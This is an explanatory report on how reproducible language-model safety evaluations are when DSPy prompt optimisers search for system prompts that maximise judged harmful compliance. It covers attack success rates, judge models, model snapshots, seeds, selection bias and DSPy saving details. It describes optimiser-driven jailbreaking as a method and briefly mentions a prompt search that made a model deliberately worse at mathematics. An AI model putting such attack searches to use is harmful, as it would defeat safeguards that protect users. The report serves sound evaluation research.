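# Reproducibility of language-model safety evaluations built on prompt-optimisation frameworks

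## What is being reproduced

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how readily the model gives harmful help when asked. Evaluators send the model a set of harmful requests, collect the answers and score them. Usually, people write the prompts by hand or take them from a published list. Some research teams now leave the wording to a prompt optimiser, an algorithm that proposes prompts, scores them and keeps those that raise a chosen metric. One framework for prompt optimisation is DSPy, an open-source project that began at Stanford. A developer writes a task as a program, and an optimiser fills in the prompts. Developers normally choose a metric such as answer accuracy, but if the metric is harm, the optimiser searches for the prompt that produces the most harmful answers.

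A result is reproducible if a second team can follow the first team's account and reach the same finding. This is harder when prompts are found by search than when they come from a fixed list, because the finding then depends on the framework's code, on chance in the search and on several models that companies host and change.

### The models in the pipeline

The target model is the one whose safety the evaluators want to measure. The judge rates how harmful each answer is. It may be a person, a simple check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. A prompt search often also uses a proposer model, which writes the candidate prompts.

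Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, built a pipeline of this kind in DSPy. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Their targets were Qwen 3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and they chose GPT-5.1 as the judge so that no model family would both answer and grade. GEPA, one of the three DSPy optimisers they ran, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its proposer. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a target, a change to it could affect the results through both the prompts it proposed and the answers it gave.

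The harmful requests in this study came from two fixed lists, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench, and the team drew 150 of them evenly from both for the search. The requests themselves stayed as they were. What the optimiser rewrote was the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives ahead of the user's question. The search began from a one-line instruction, and after each round the optimiser used the judge's scores to propose another. Shamsi and colleagues wrote the goal as an optimisation problem:

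> optimised prompt = the system prompt *s* that maximises the average of *J*(*x*, *M*(*s*, *x*)) over the requests *x*

Here *M*(*s*, *x*) is the target model's answer to request *x* under system prompt *s*, and *J* is the judge's score for that answer. No search can try every possible system prompt, so the optimiser returns the best of those it tried on the requests it had. The evaluators supply the prompt in an evaluation with a fixed list, but here the search produces it, so a second team that reruns the search may get a different prompt.

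### Two ways to score harm

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests whose answers the judge marks as harmful compliance. If a team sends 50 harmful requests and the judge marks 12 of the answers as harmful compliance, the rate is 24%.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how many answers the team collects for each request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition under which a request counts as a success if any one of up to *K* answers passes the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 1%, one try gives 1% and 90 tries give about 60%, though the model is no less safe on any single try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison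 of two jailbreaking methods, where one method had 392 answers per request and the other had one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance becomes 98%. They also reviewed the literature and found that definitions of the rate are frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. Readers of such papers cannot tell which number to try to reproduce.

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, an evaluation can use a continuous harm score, usually between 0 and 1. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) computes its score from whether the model refused, how specific the answer was, and how convincing it was. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the evaluators rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1.

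> score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has rescaled values of 0.75 and 0.5, so its score is 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. Shamsi and colleagues instead asked their judge for a single "danger score". Their written guidance placed clear refusals near 0, borderline material between 0.3 and 0.6, and detailed, actionable help above 0.9.

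Converting a mean harm score into an attack success rate requires the scores of the individual answers. Four answers that score 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 have a mean of 0.5, and so do four answers that all score 0.5. If success means a score above 0.5, the cut-off Nguyen and colleagues use, the first set has a success rate of 50% and the second a rate of zero. A second team that has only the published mean therefore cannot check a claim about how often the model complied.

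A judge can give repeatable results without measuring the right thing. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion it stands in for, and they illustrate the gap with a deliberately silly rule that calls an answer undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any team that applied this rule to the same stored answers would get the same rate, even though the rate has nothing to do with safety.

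### Model names and what stands behind them

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users send it requests without holding the weights. Souly and colleagues note that a hosted judge is convenient but its results may not be reproducible if the provider changes it, while a judge on one's own hardware gives reproducible results but takes more setup. They released both kinds of judge: a set of scoring instructions for use with a hosted model, and a small fine-tuned model that runs on a single graphics processor.

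Reproducibility depends more on how evaluators use a model than on its licence. Shamsi and colleagues tested two open-weight models and two proprietary ones, all through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host the models. Evaluators can store a copy of Qwen 3 8B, but this helps others reproduce a result only if the evaluators ran the stored copy.

Evaluators identify a hosted model by the name its provider gives it. A snapshot is an identifier for one dated version of a model, and an alias is a general name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. OpenAI, for example, lists the alias gpt-5.5 and the snapshot gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Google says that its stable models "usually don't change" and that it replaces the model behind a "latest" name with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email.

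A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a fixed snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI uses the word "snapshot" for a name whose underlying model changes. An August entry in its *Changelog* announces an update to the "chat-latest" snapshot, which points to whichever model is newest in ChatGPT. An evaluator who writes only "we used the snapshot" may therefore mean a fixed model or a name whose underlying model changes.

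Even a true snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but it warns that the serving infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change. It expects these changes to cause only minor differences in behaviour, which is probably right for most users. But a safety evaluation measures refusals, and a new safety classifier in front of the model could alter them. A silent change is any change in a hosted model's behaviour while its name stays the same, whether because an alias now points to a different snapshot or because the infrastructure around fixed weights changed. Providers also retire models, after which no one can query them.

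### What a score depends on

The score that a team reports is a function of at least nine inputs:

> score = *f*(program code, framework version, optimiser settings and seed, data split, proposer model, target model, judge, serving settings, date)

| Input | What it covers | Who can keep it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The steps of the task and the places where a prompt goes | The research team |
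| Framework version | The release of DSPy whose code runs the search | The research team, if it records and stores the release |
| Optimiser settings and seed | The algorithm, its budget, and the number that starts its random choices | The research team |
| Data split | Which requests guide the search and which ones serve for the final test | The research team |
| Proposer model | The model that writes candidate prompts | The provider, unless the team runs stored weights |
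| Target model | The model under test | The provider, unless the team runs stored weights |
| Judge | The model or classifier, its instructions and its cut-off for success | The team for the instructions and cut-off; the provider for a hosted model |
| Serving settings | Temperature, length limits, routing and filters | The team for what it sends with the request; the provider for the rest |
| Date | When the search and the final test took place | Nobody |

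Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Shamsi and colleagues ran their targets at 0.7 and their judge at 1.0, so the same request could produce different answers, and the same answer could receive different scores. They also fixed a global random seed of 42. This controls the random choices in their own program, but it doesn't control sampling on a provider's servers unless the provider offers a seed setting and the team uses it. With hosted models, *f* is therefore not strictly a function, since identical inputs can give different scores, and a reported score is better understood as one draw from a range.

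There are three stages in *f*. The search produces an optimised prompt, the target model answers the test requests under that prompt, and the judge scores the answers. Both the search and the final test use the target model and the judge. If a provider changes the judge between two runs, the second run may differ because the judge scores the final answers differently, or because it led the search to a different prompt.

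### Three things a second team might do

The least demanding repetition is re-scoring, in which the second team judges the stored answers again without calling the target model. It needs the requests, the answers, and the judge with its instructions and settings. Agreement using the same judge confirms that the grading and arithmetic can be reproduced, while agreement using a different judge confirms that the finding did not depend on one grader. Nguyen and colleagues hold that a fair comparison between judges requires both to score the same stored answers.

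The stored record should include every answer the target gave to each request, because another judge might have picked a different one as the most harmful. Some searches also stop as soon as the judge rates an answer as successful, so the further answers that a search with a stricter judge would have collected were never generated. Chouldechova and colleagues note that correcting such problems later is often infeasible unless the experimenters logged their data at a very granular level, and they ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were insufficient. Teams may also hesitate to publish harmful answers. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's response adds no new hazard.

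In a frozen-prompt rerun, the second team sends the saved optimised prompt to the target model again with the test requests, and the judge scores the new answers. The team needs the serving settings, access to the same model snapshot, and the exact text of the prompt, including any worked examples the optimiser added. A matching score confirms that this prompt still has the same effect on this model, but it does not show that the optimiser would find such a prompt again. A different score is harder to interpret because the cause may be chance, an unannounced change in the target, or a change in the judge. Re-scoring the old answers with the current judge helps to separate these causes. If the scores are the same as before, the judge probably did not cause the difference.

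Re-optimisation means running the whole search again, which requires everything in the table and the money for all the model calls. Only this tests a claim about the method, for instance that a given optimiser can raise a given model's harm score to a certain level. The new search may well produce a differently worded prompt. If that prompt's score is close to the old one, the claim about the method still holds, but any conclusions drawn from the wording of the first prompt would need to be reconsidered.

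Calling a result "replicated" tells readers very little unless the report also states which of these the second team did.

### The claim in the DSPy paper

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the framework, describes a compiler that takes a program, a small training set and a metric, and returns a version of the program with better prompts. Compiling here means running the optimiser. Khattab and colleagues hoped researchers would shift from asking how language models compare on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to asking how they compare on it "with program P when compiled with strategy S". They called this "a well-defined and reproducible run".

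Their results show why the older question was too vague. On 300 development problems, GPT-3.5 got 24.0% right with a one-step program and no compilation, and 88.3% with a program that made it reason before answering, once the compiler had supplied worked examples and combined several copies of the program. A GPT-3.5 score on GSM8K reported without P and S could be either number, or anything between. Naming them is an improvement on using an unpublished hand-written prompt.

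It is unclear whether P and S are enough for reproducibility. They cover the program code and the optimiser, and on a generous reading the training data and metric too. They leave out the framework version, the serving settings and the date, and they identify a hosted model only as precisely as its name does. When the compiler picked worked examples at random, Khattab and colleagues reported the average of three to five runs, so they did not treat every run as exactly repeatable. Their GSM8K metric was easy to reproduce because it compares the final number in the answer with the correct one, which any computer will do the same way next year. DSPy also allows a metric to be a whole language-model program. A safety evaluation that uses a model as its judge has this kind of metric, so the definition of the run includes another model that can change.

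On a modest reading, the claim is that P and S specify what another team should run, which is hard to dispute. On a stronger reading, the other team will also get the same score within a stated margin. Because compiling is the search, the stronger claim is about re-optimisation, the most demanding of the three repetitions. It would fail if, with P and S unchanged, the score moved by more than the differences that researchers want to report.

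## How a prompt optimiser reaches its result

Two runs of the same search can give different scores only if the search involves chance or a model's output. DSPy's published source code and the papers describing its optimisers show where these enter the search, so a reader can identify the sources of variation before running any experiment.

### From a program to a prompt

The smallest part of a DSPy program is a signature, which describes one step. Khattab and colleagues define it as a set of input fields, a set of output fields and an optional instruction. For example, "question -> answer" is a complete signature. DSPy expands the field names into text in the prompt, so even renaming a field changes the prompt.

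A module uses the signature to call the model. The basic module, Predict, stores the signature and a list of worked examples, which is initially empty. Another module, ChainOfThought, adds an output field for reasoning and then calls Predict. In the 2023 design, Predict also turned the signature, the examples and the new input into prompt text on each call, and extracted the output fields from the model's reply. Current versions of DSPy leave both tasks to a separate component, the adapter, so changing the adapter can change the text that the same program sends to a model.

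The metric takes a dataset item and the program's output, and returns a score. In a safety evaluation, the metric sends the target's answer to the judge, so every score in the search depends on one answer and one verdict.

DSPy includes about a dozen optimisers. According to DSPy's *Optimizers* guide, each one changes the instructions, the worked examples, the model's weights or some combination of these. MIPROv2 and SIMBA change instructions and examples, while GEPA changes only instructions. Because all three don't change the weights, evaluators can use them on hosted models.

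### MIPROv2

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, and DSPy now includes its second version. The algorithm first prepares worked examples and instructions, then searches for the best combination.

MIPROv2 collects worked examples by running the program on randomly drawn training items and keeping the runs that score well enough. In a safety evaluation, the target model generates the answers and the judge's scores determine which ones are kept. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that the judge scores at 0.49 the first time and 0.51 the second is available as an example only the second time.

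The proposer model then writes candidate instructions. According to DSPy's documentation, it works from the examples just collected, model-written summaries of the training data and the program's code, and a tip such as "be concise" that the optimiser picks at random. If the team does not name a proposer, DSPy uses the team's default model, which may be the target model.

In the last stage, the optimiser runs a series of trials. In each trial it picks one instruction and one set of examples for every module and scores the combination on a random mini-batch, by default 35 items from the validation set. Every few trials, it takes the combination with the best average mini-batch score so far and scores it on the whole validation set. At the end it returns the combination that scored highest on the whole set.

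MIPROv2 chooses which combination to try next using the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a form of Bayesian search, from the open-source library Optuna. *dspy optuna prompt optimization* (bsbarkur, 2026) describes how the estimator works. It fits one distribution, *l*(*x*), to the combinations that scored well and another, *g*(*x*), to those that scored poorly, then favours new combinations for which *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) is high. Because it needs scores to fit these distributions, Optuna's sampler chooses at random until a set number of trials has finished.

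Chance errors in early scores can therefore steer the search. The typical size of such an error, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* on *n* independent items, or about 0.085 when *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 35. If one combination has a true rate of 0.6 and another 0.5, and each gets its own mini-batch of 35 items, the better one will score lower about one time in five. The estimator may then spend its next trials near the worse one.

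Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out that this stage is also limited to choosing among the proposals it already has. If the proposer writes a very effective instruction in one run but not in another, the second run cannot find it, however many trials it uses.

### GEPA

GEPA revises its prompts as it goes. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the items into a feedback set, from which the algorithm learns, and a validation set, on which it compares candidates. The pool of candidates at first contains only the starting prompt. Each round then runs as follows:

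1. GEPA draws a candidate from the pool at random, with better odds for candidates that lead on more validation items.
2. It draws a mini-batch from the feedback set, three items by default in DSPy, and runs the candidate on it. The target answers and the judge scores.
3. The reflection model, GEPA's name for the proposer, reads the prompt, the answers, the scores and any written feedback, and writes a new prompt.
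4. The target answers the same three items under the new prompt. If the average score has risen, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation item.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

A revision can easily pass the test in step 4 by luck. If the new prompt is as good as the old one and each answer independently succeeds half the time, the two prompts tie on three items with probability 20/64. The new prompt wins half of the remaining cases, so about 34% of such revisions enter the pool. They are usually identified later by their full validation score, but until then they can become the starting point for further revisions.

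The draw in step 1 rests on Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every item and better on at least one. GEPA finds the leaders on each item, removes any that another candidate dominates, and gives each survivor a chance in proportion to the number of items on which it leads. Here is a made-up pool with three validation requests:

| Prompt | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Average |
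|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

B dominates C, so C drops out. A leads on one request and B on two, which gives A a one-third chance of selection and B two-thirds. A remains a candidate despite its low average because it scores highest on request 1. If the judge had given B's answer to request 3 a score of 0.7 instead of 0.8, C would be the sole leader on that request, and each prompt would have a one-third chance. A change of 0.1 in a single score can therefore change the rest of the search.

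For a program with two modules and 100 examples, DSPy's *GEPA in depth* puts the "medium" budget for a full run at about 1,740 metric calls and about 12 revisions.

The optimiser's settings also affect the result. DSPy's version of GEPA has a setting, on by default, that lets it merge two successful candidates into one. When Agrawal and colleagues added merging on IFBench, a test of instruction following, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 52.72 to 55.95, but Qwen3 8B's fell from 38.61 to 28.23, below the 36.90 it scored without optimisation. A description of a GEPA run is therefore incomplete unless it states whether merging was on.

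### SIMBA

SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent) takes eight steps by default, each on a mini-batch of 32 training items. The whole procedure is in its source code, which DSPy publishes with the documentation.

In each step, SIMBA makes six copies of the program's model with different sampling settings and runs each of 32 items once with each copy. For each of these 192 runs, it draws one of the program versions it has built so far, with probability proportional to exp(average score/0.2). If there are only two versions, with average scores of 0.6 and 0.5, SIMBA draws the better one about 62% of the time.

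SIMBA then ranks the items by the gap between their best and worst scores and builds its changes on those with the largest gaps. In a safety evaluation, these are requests that the target sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Part of the gap comes from differences between the versions and part from chance. The *Optimizers* guide instead describes SIMBA as picking the worst-scoring items, so a team that rebuilt the algorithm from the guide would write a different search from the one in the code.

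SIMBA works down the ranked items and creates up to seven new versions. For each, it draws an existing version as a base and drops some worked examples at random. It then randomly either adds a successful answer as a new worked example or has a model examine that item's runs and write a rule for the prompt. The target model then answers all 32 items under every new version, and SIMBA records the best one as that step's winner.

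After the last step, SIMBA scores up to seven programs on the full training set and returns the one with the highest score. The seven include the original program and an evenly spaced selection of the step winners. With eight steps, the winners of steps 2 and 6 aren't scored on the full training set, however well they did on their mini-batches.

### What a seed fixes

The table separates the random draws that the optimiser makes in its own code from its calls to models.

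| Optimiser | Random draws in the optimiser's code | Calls to models |
|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2 | Training items for worked examples; the tip; mini-batches; the sampler's choices | Proposer for summaries and instructions; target and judge for examples and every trial |
| GEPA | The candidate to revise; the feedback mini-batch | Reflection model for each revision; target and judge for every score |
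| SIMBA | Order of items; version for each run; base for each new version; examples to drop; type of change | A model for the written rules; target and judge for every run |

GEPA's seed controls the optimiser's own random choices, such as the order in which it shuffles the items, so a second team using the same seed will get the same order. GEPA does not pass the seed to the reflection model, the target or the judge. DSPy's developers advise GEPA users to set the seed to "ensure consistent results across runs with the same configuration", but on the same page they recommend a reflection model at temperature 1.0.

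Once a single model reply differs between two runs, the same random numbers can lead to different decisions. MIPROv2's sampler may pick instruction 3 in both runs, but the proposer has written a different instruction 3. In GEPA, the same random number can select a different candidate because each candidate's odds of selection have changed. In SIMBA, if an attempt to write a rule fails, the code moves to the next item and uses more random numbers, which shifts every later draw.

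A seed makes a search repeatable only if the model's replies are repeatable too. Agrawal and colleagues cached the replies in their code-generation experiments, so that a repeated request returned the same text.

A team can also easily report the wrong seed. MIPROv2 uses seed 9 by default and handles a seed passed at compile time with the expression "seed or self.seed". Python treats 0 as false, so a team that passes seed 0 at compile time gets seed 9 instead. GEPA and SIMBA each create a random-number generator from their own seed setting, which is 0 by default. The global seed of 42 that Shamsi and colleagues report would not affect those generators unless they also passed it to the optimisers.

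### Why the winning score is too high

All three optimisers return the candidate with the highest measured score. That score depends on both the candidate's quality and chance, so choosing the highest favours lucky candidates and tends to overstate how good they are. Statisticians call this overstatement selection bias.

A GEPA run at the "medium" budget offers a convenient size for an example. Its 12 revisions and the starting prompt make 13 candidates. Suppose all 13 are equally good, with a true success rate of 0.5, and each gets a score on 100 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. If the errors are independent, then

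> expected score of the winner ≈ true rate + *m* × standard error

where *m* is the average size of the largest of 13 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.67. The winner will score about 0.58 on average, which is 0.08 too high. A report would show an improvement of eight percentage points when the search has achieved nothing.

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, *m* is about 2.5 and the excess is about 0.125. More items reduce the excess, and 400 per candidate would halve the original excess to about 0.04. The excess is largest when all candidates are equally good, because luck alone then decides the winner. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it will win regardless of luck, and its score will be close to its true value on average.

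The calculation changes when all candidates face the same items, as they do on a fixed validation set. Some chance error is then common to all of them. If the 100 requests happen to be unusually easy ones, all 13 scores go up together, and this can't help any candidate win. Only the error that differs between candidates produces selection bias. If a fraction *ρ* of the error variance is common to all, the excess becomes

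> excess ≈ *m* × standard error × √(1 − *ρ*)

Suppose that in the wider population half the requests succeed with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, whichever candidate is used. The common fraction is then 0.36, and the excess falls from 0.083 to 0.067. If every request either always succeeds or always fails, whichever candidate is used, all candidates get identical scores and there is no selection bias. Real prompts differ in which requests they succeed on, which makes the common fraction smaller. The shared error also remains in the reported score, so the winner looks more effective than it is if the set of requests is easy and less effective if the set is hard.

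A held-out test set removes the bias because its items played no part in choosing the winner. The winner's test score is as likely to be too low as too high. In the example it will average 0.5, still with a standard error of 0.05 on 100 items. This works only if the team tests the chosen candidate alone. The bias returns if the team tests all 13 candidates and reports the best, or repeats the search until the test score looks good.

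None of the three optimisers runs this final test, so the team has to set aside requests for it. If the user doesn't supply a separate validation set, GEPA uses the training set and logs a warning that this causes overfitting. SIMBA always uses the training set to choose its winner.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran each optimiser five times on seven tasks and reported average scores on training and test items. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the fair comparison is between gains over the unoptimised program. On ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles with nested negation, MIPRO gained 17.6 points on the training items and 10.3 on the test items. The training gain was larger on five of the seven tasks, by 0.8 to 7.3 points, and the test gain was larger on the other two, by 2.3 and 2.7 points. Selection bias is only one cause of the gap between training and test gains, because the training items also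 supplied the worked examples and shaped the instructions.

Testing on held-out requests does not reveal errors that the judge makes consistently. If the judge overrates long, confident answers that contain nothing useful, a search that maximises its score will tend to find prompts that produce such answers, and the judge will overrate them on the held-out requests too. To detect this, the team needs a different judge or human raters.

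### Why a failed search does not show safety

Let *V*(*s*) be the average score the judge would give over the whole population of requests under system prompt *s*, and let *ŝ* be the prompt that an attack search returns. Then

> *V*(*ŝ*) ≤ maximum of *V*(*s*) over all possible prompts

The harm score *V*(*ŝ*) of the prompt the search found is therefore a lower bound on what a stronger search could find. Evaluators have to estimate *V*(*ŝ*). The score from the search itself is a poor estimate because selection bias may have pushed it above even the true maximum. A held-out score, reduced to allow for its standard error, is much safer. The bound applies to harm as this judge measures it, so any systematic error in the judge carries over to it.

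A search can fall far short of the score that a different selection rule would reach. Agrawal and colleagues ran three versions of GEPA on Qwen3 8B that differed only in how they chose the next candidate to revise. On HoVer, a task of finding the documents needed to check a claim, the unoptimised program scored 35.33. A search that kept the top four candidates reached 41.00, one that always revised the current best reached 45.33, and the Pareto rule reached 52.33. In one run they illustrate, the search that always revised the current best found an improvement in its first round, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. A team that ran only the weakest of these searches would have no evidence that a score of 52.33 was possible.

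These tests measure capability, but the inequality holds for any metric. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for an instruction that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics while leaving the task intact. The share of correct answers fell from 76% to 10%. Testing only the ordinary instruction would have given no reason to suspect this weakness.

Suppose one team reports a harm score of 0.6, and a second team repeats the search and reaches 0.2. The provider may have made the model safer, or the second search may have drawn worse proposals and mini-batches by chance. Rerunning the first team's frozen prompt helps distinguish these explanations. If it still scores about 0.6, the weakness remains and the second search failed to find it. If it now scores 0.2, that prompt has stopped working, but another might still reach 0.6.

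A search that reaches 0.6 on one model and 0.3 on another does not show that the second model is safer. Both numbers are lower bounds, and the search may have suited the first model better.

A failed search gives some information if evaluators know how often that search succeeds when there is something to find. If a single run finds a certain kind of weakness with probability *q*, the chance that *k* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* = 0.5, five runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time, so five failures would be good evidence against that kind of weakness. But evaluators can estimate *q* only for weaknesses that someone has already found, and it may be close to zero for the others.

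## What the framework saves and what a version number covers

A frozen-prompt rerun needs the exact text that the target model received. DSPy can save an optimised program to a file, but the file does not contain that text. DSPy builds the prompt on every call from the saved instructions, the program's code and wording in the installed release, so the same file can produce a different prompt after an upgrade.

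The latest DSPy release is 3.5.0, which pepy.tech's *dspy-ai* page dates to 10 November 2026, but many downloads are of older versions. Over one three-month period, version 3.1.3 accounted for 18.1% of downloads under the package name dspy-ai, 3.2.1 for 14.6% and 3.3.1 for 11.5%. These figures include automated downloads, so they don't show how many researchers use each version. If a paper mentions only "DSPy", its experiments could have used any of these versions.

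Release notes and source code are strong evidence of what changed between versions. They rarely measure how far a score moves as a result.

### What a saved program contains

DSPy's *Saving and loading* guide, as it stood in June 2026, describes two ways to save. State-only saving writes what the optimiser produced, normally to a JSON file that anyone can read in a text editor. A simplified file for a program with one module looks like this:

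```
{
  "predict": {
    "demos": [ worked examples ],
    "signature": {
      "instructions": "the optimised instruction",
      "fields": [ prefix and description of each field ]
    },
    "lm": { model name, cache setting, retries, temperature }
  },
  "metadata": { versions of Python, DSPy and cloudpickle }
}
```

To use this file, a second team also needs the program's source code, because it has to build the program before loading the saved state into it. Field names and types come from the code, so if someone has renamed a field since the save, the reloaded program sends the new name to the model. DSPy's version check does not cover the program's source code.

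Whole-program saving, available since DSPy 2.6.0, uses the cloudpickle library to store the program as a Python object. The saved object may still leave out code, because by default cloudpickle records where to import a developer's own classes from instead of storing them. Loading then fails on a machine without those files. To embed them, the developer has to list the relevant modules when saving. Loading the object can also run arbitrary code, a risk the JSON file doesn't carry, so DSPy refuses to load it unless the user sets a flag to accept that risk.

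DSPy's documentation is inconsistent about whether the state file identifies the model. The guide lists the model's name and settings among the file's contents. In a shorter tutorial, also titled *Saving and loading*, the developers write that the file leaves out the provider and the temperature. Both descriptions can be true, because a user can attach a model to one module or set a default model for the whole session, and probably only an attached model is saved in the file. Evaluators can check whether the model was saved by looking at the file's "lm" entry.

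Even if the file names the model, DSPy discards the server address on loading unless the user asks to keep it. The developers chose this so that a saved program would not contact somebody else's internal server. In a safety evaluation, this could change which copy of the model is tested. If one team ran an open-weight model from stored weights on its own machine, a second team that loads the file may send its requests to the default address for that model name, where a company hosts a different copy.

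Neither form of saving includes the history of calls. According to DSPy's *Language Models* guide, each history entry holds the messages, settings, response, token usage and cost. A frozen-prompt rerun needs the messages, but DSPy keeps them only in memory. DSPy's source code also removes the oldest entry once the history reaches its size limit, so a long search can lose its early calls before it ends. The team itself has to write the history to disk.

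### Three version numbers out of many

Both forms of saving record the versions of Python, DSPy and cloudpickle. When a user loads the program, DSPy compares them with the installed versions. If they differ, it logs a warning and loads the program anyway. The developers reason that a strict check would force users to keep outdated installations. That makes sense for someone maintaining an application, but an evaluator cannot conclude from a successful load that the program will send the same prompts.

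DSPy also depends on packages whose versions it does not store, such as GEPA. DSPy 3.0.4 moved to GEPA 0.0.17, DSPy 3.1.0 to 0.0.22, and the beta release DSPy 3.3.0b1 to 0.1.1. Another was LiteLLM, which translated DSPy's calls into each provider's format. DSPy 3.2.1 removed the upper limit on the LiteLLM version it would accept, so two teams that installed that release a few months apart could have different versions of LiteLLM even though their saved programs recorded the same three version numbers.

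Dependency pinning avoids this problem. The team records the exact version of every installed package, usually in a lock file, and a second team installs those versions. The Python Package Index, from which most users install DSPy, also lists a checksum for each release file. Khattab and colleagues published two files there for version 3.5.0, and the second team can use the checksums to confirm that its files match.

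A missing package can make a search worse without any error message. DSPy 3.0.0b1 stopped installing the `datasets` package, and 3.0.0b3 restored it. Without the package, the step in which MIPROv2 collects worked examples "would fail silently, leading to worse optimization", according to the 3.0.0b3 release notes (DSPy, 2025). Before the fix, two teams with the same program, seed and DSPy version could run different searches because only one had installed `datasets` for another project. In a safety evaluation, the weaker search might find less harm, though the notes do not give the size of the effect.

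### From the saved program to the request

The adapter turns a program into messages. According to DSPy's *Adapters* guide, it writes a system message from the field descriptions, an explanation of the answer format and the optimised instruction. It then adds a user message and an assistant message for each worked example, followed by the new input.

> text sent = adapter(saved instructions and examples, fields in the code, format wording in the release, new input)

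The state file supplies only the first of these, along with the field descriptions. It does not name the adapter, which the user sets for the whole session. With the default, ChatAdapter, the model has to mark each field of its answer with the field's name between brackets and hash signs. With JSONAdapter it has to return a JSON object, and with XMLAdapter it has to use tags. So one saved program can produce three different prompts in the same version of DSPy.

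ChatAdapter can also switch formats during a run. If it cannot find the expected markers in an answer, it resends the request through JSONAdapter. The developers included this fallback so that DSPy would work with models that format their answers poorly. A refusal in ordinary prose may also lack the markers, in which case DSPy gives the target a second chance to comply.

Suppose a target complies with 10% of requests in either format, and half of its refusals lack the markers. DSPy resends 45% of the requests, and the target complies with a tenth of those. The measured attack success rate is then

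> 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.145

or 14.5%, although the target complies only 10% of the time on a single try. In practice the rates in the two formats may differ, because JSONAdapter, where the model supports it, restricts the output to a fixed structure and so may change how the model refuses. Evaluators can turn the fallback off with one setting, and DSPy's developers recommend doing so in tests. An evaluation that leaves it on should count the resent requests.

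### Documented changes between versions

A change of default settings shows how an upgrade can affect a program whose code stays the same. An older copy of DSPy's documentation lists a default temperature of 0.0 and a limit of 1,000 output tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write. Release 3.0.4 replaced both defaults with "None", which leaves the choice to the provider. For a developer who never set either value, the request changed as follows:

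| Part of the request | With the older defaults | From 3.0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Instruction, examples and input | The same |
| Temperature | 0.0 | Provider's default |
| Output limit | 1,000 tokens | Provider's default |

At temperature 0, a model almost always picks the most likely next token. At temperature 1, it picks each token in proportion to its probability. If the first word of a reply determines whether the model refuses or complies, and the probability of refusal is 70%, the model will almost always refuse at temperature 0 but comply in about three tries out of ten at temperature 1. Removing the length limit could also raise harm scores if the judge had been rating answers that were cut off before the specific details.

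When an upgrade changes the default temperature, the temperature a program uses depends on how the team reloads it. If the saved file includes a model with temperature 0.0, the program keeps that value after the upgrade. If the team rebuilds the model from code that doesn't set a temperature, the program uses the new default.

Other changes alter the wording of prompts. Release 3.0.4 corrected the markers in XMLAdapter and a spelling error in a prompt that asks a model to describe the training data. MIPROv2's proposer uses such descriptions, so the spelling correction could lead to different candidate instructions. Since a later DSPy release, BAMLAdapter has used the explanatory text that developers write in their code to describe structured data to the model. A developer who edits this text to help colleagues may therefore also change the prompt.

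The release notes for 3.3.0b1 give the old and new wording for one change to GEPA. GEPA's reflection template, the text used to get a model to revise a prompt, has slots for the current instruction and the feedback.

| Slot | Name before GEPA 0.1.1 | Name from GEPA 0.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current instruction | curr_instructions | curr_param |
| Answers and feedback | inputs_outputs_feedback | side_info |

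The reflection model does not receive these names, because GEPA replaces them with the actual text. The change matters to a team that wrote its own template with the old names. From this release, DSPy's version of GEPA stops with an error if given such a template, so the team will notice the change, whereas a changed default temperature causes no error.

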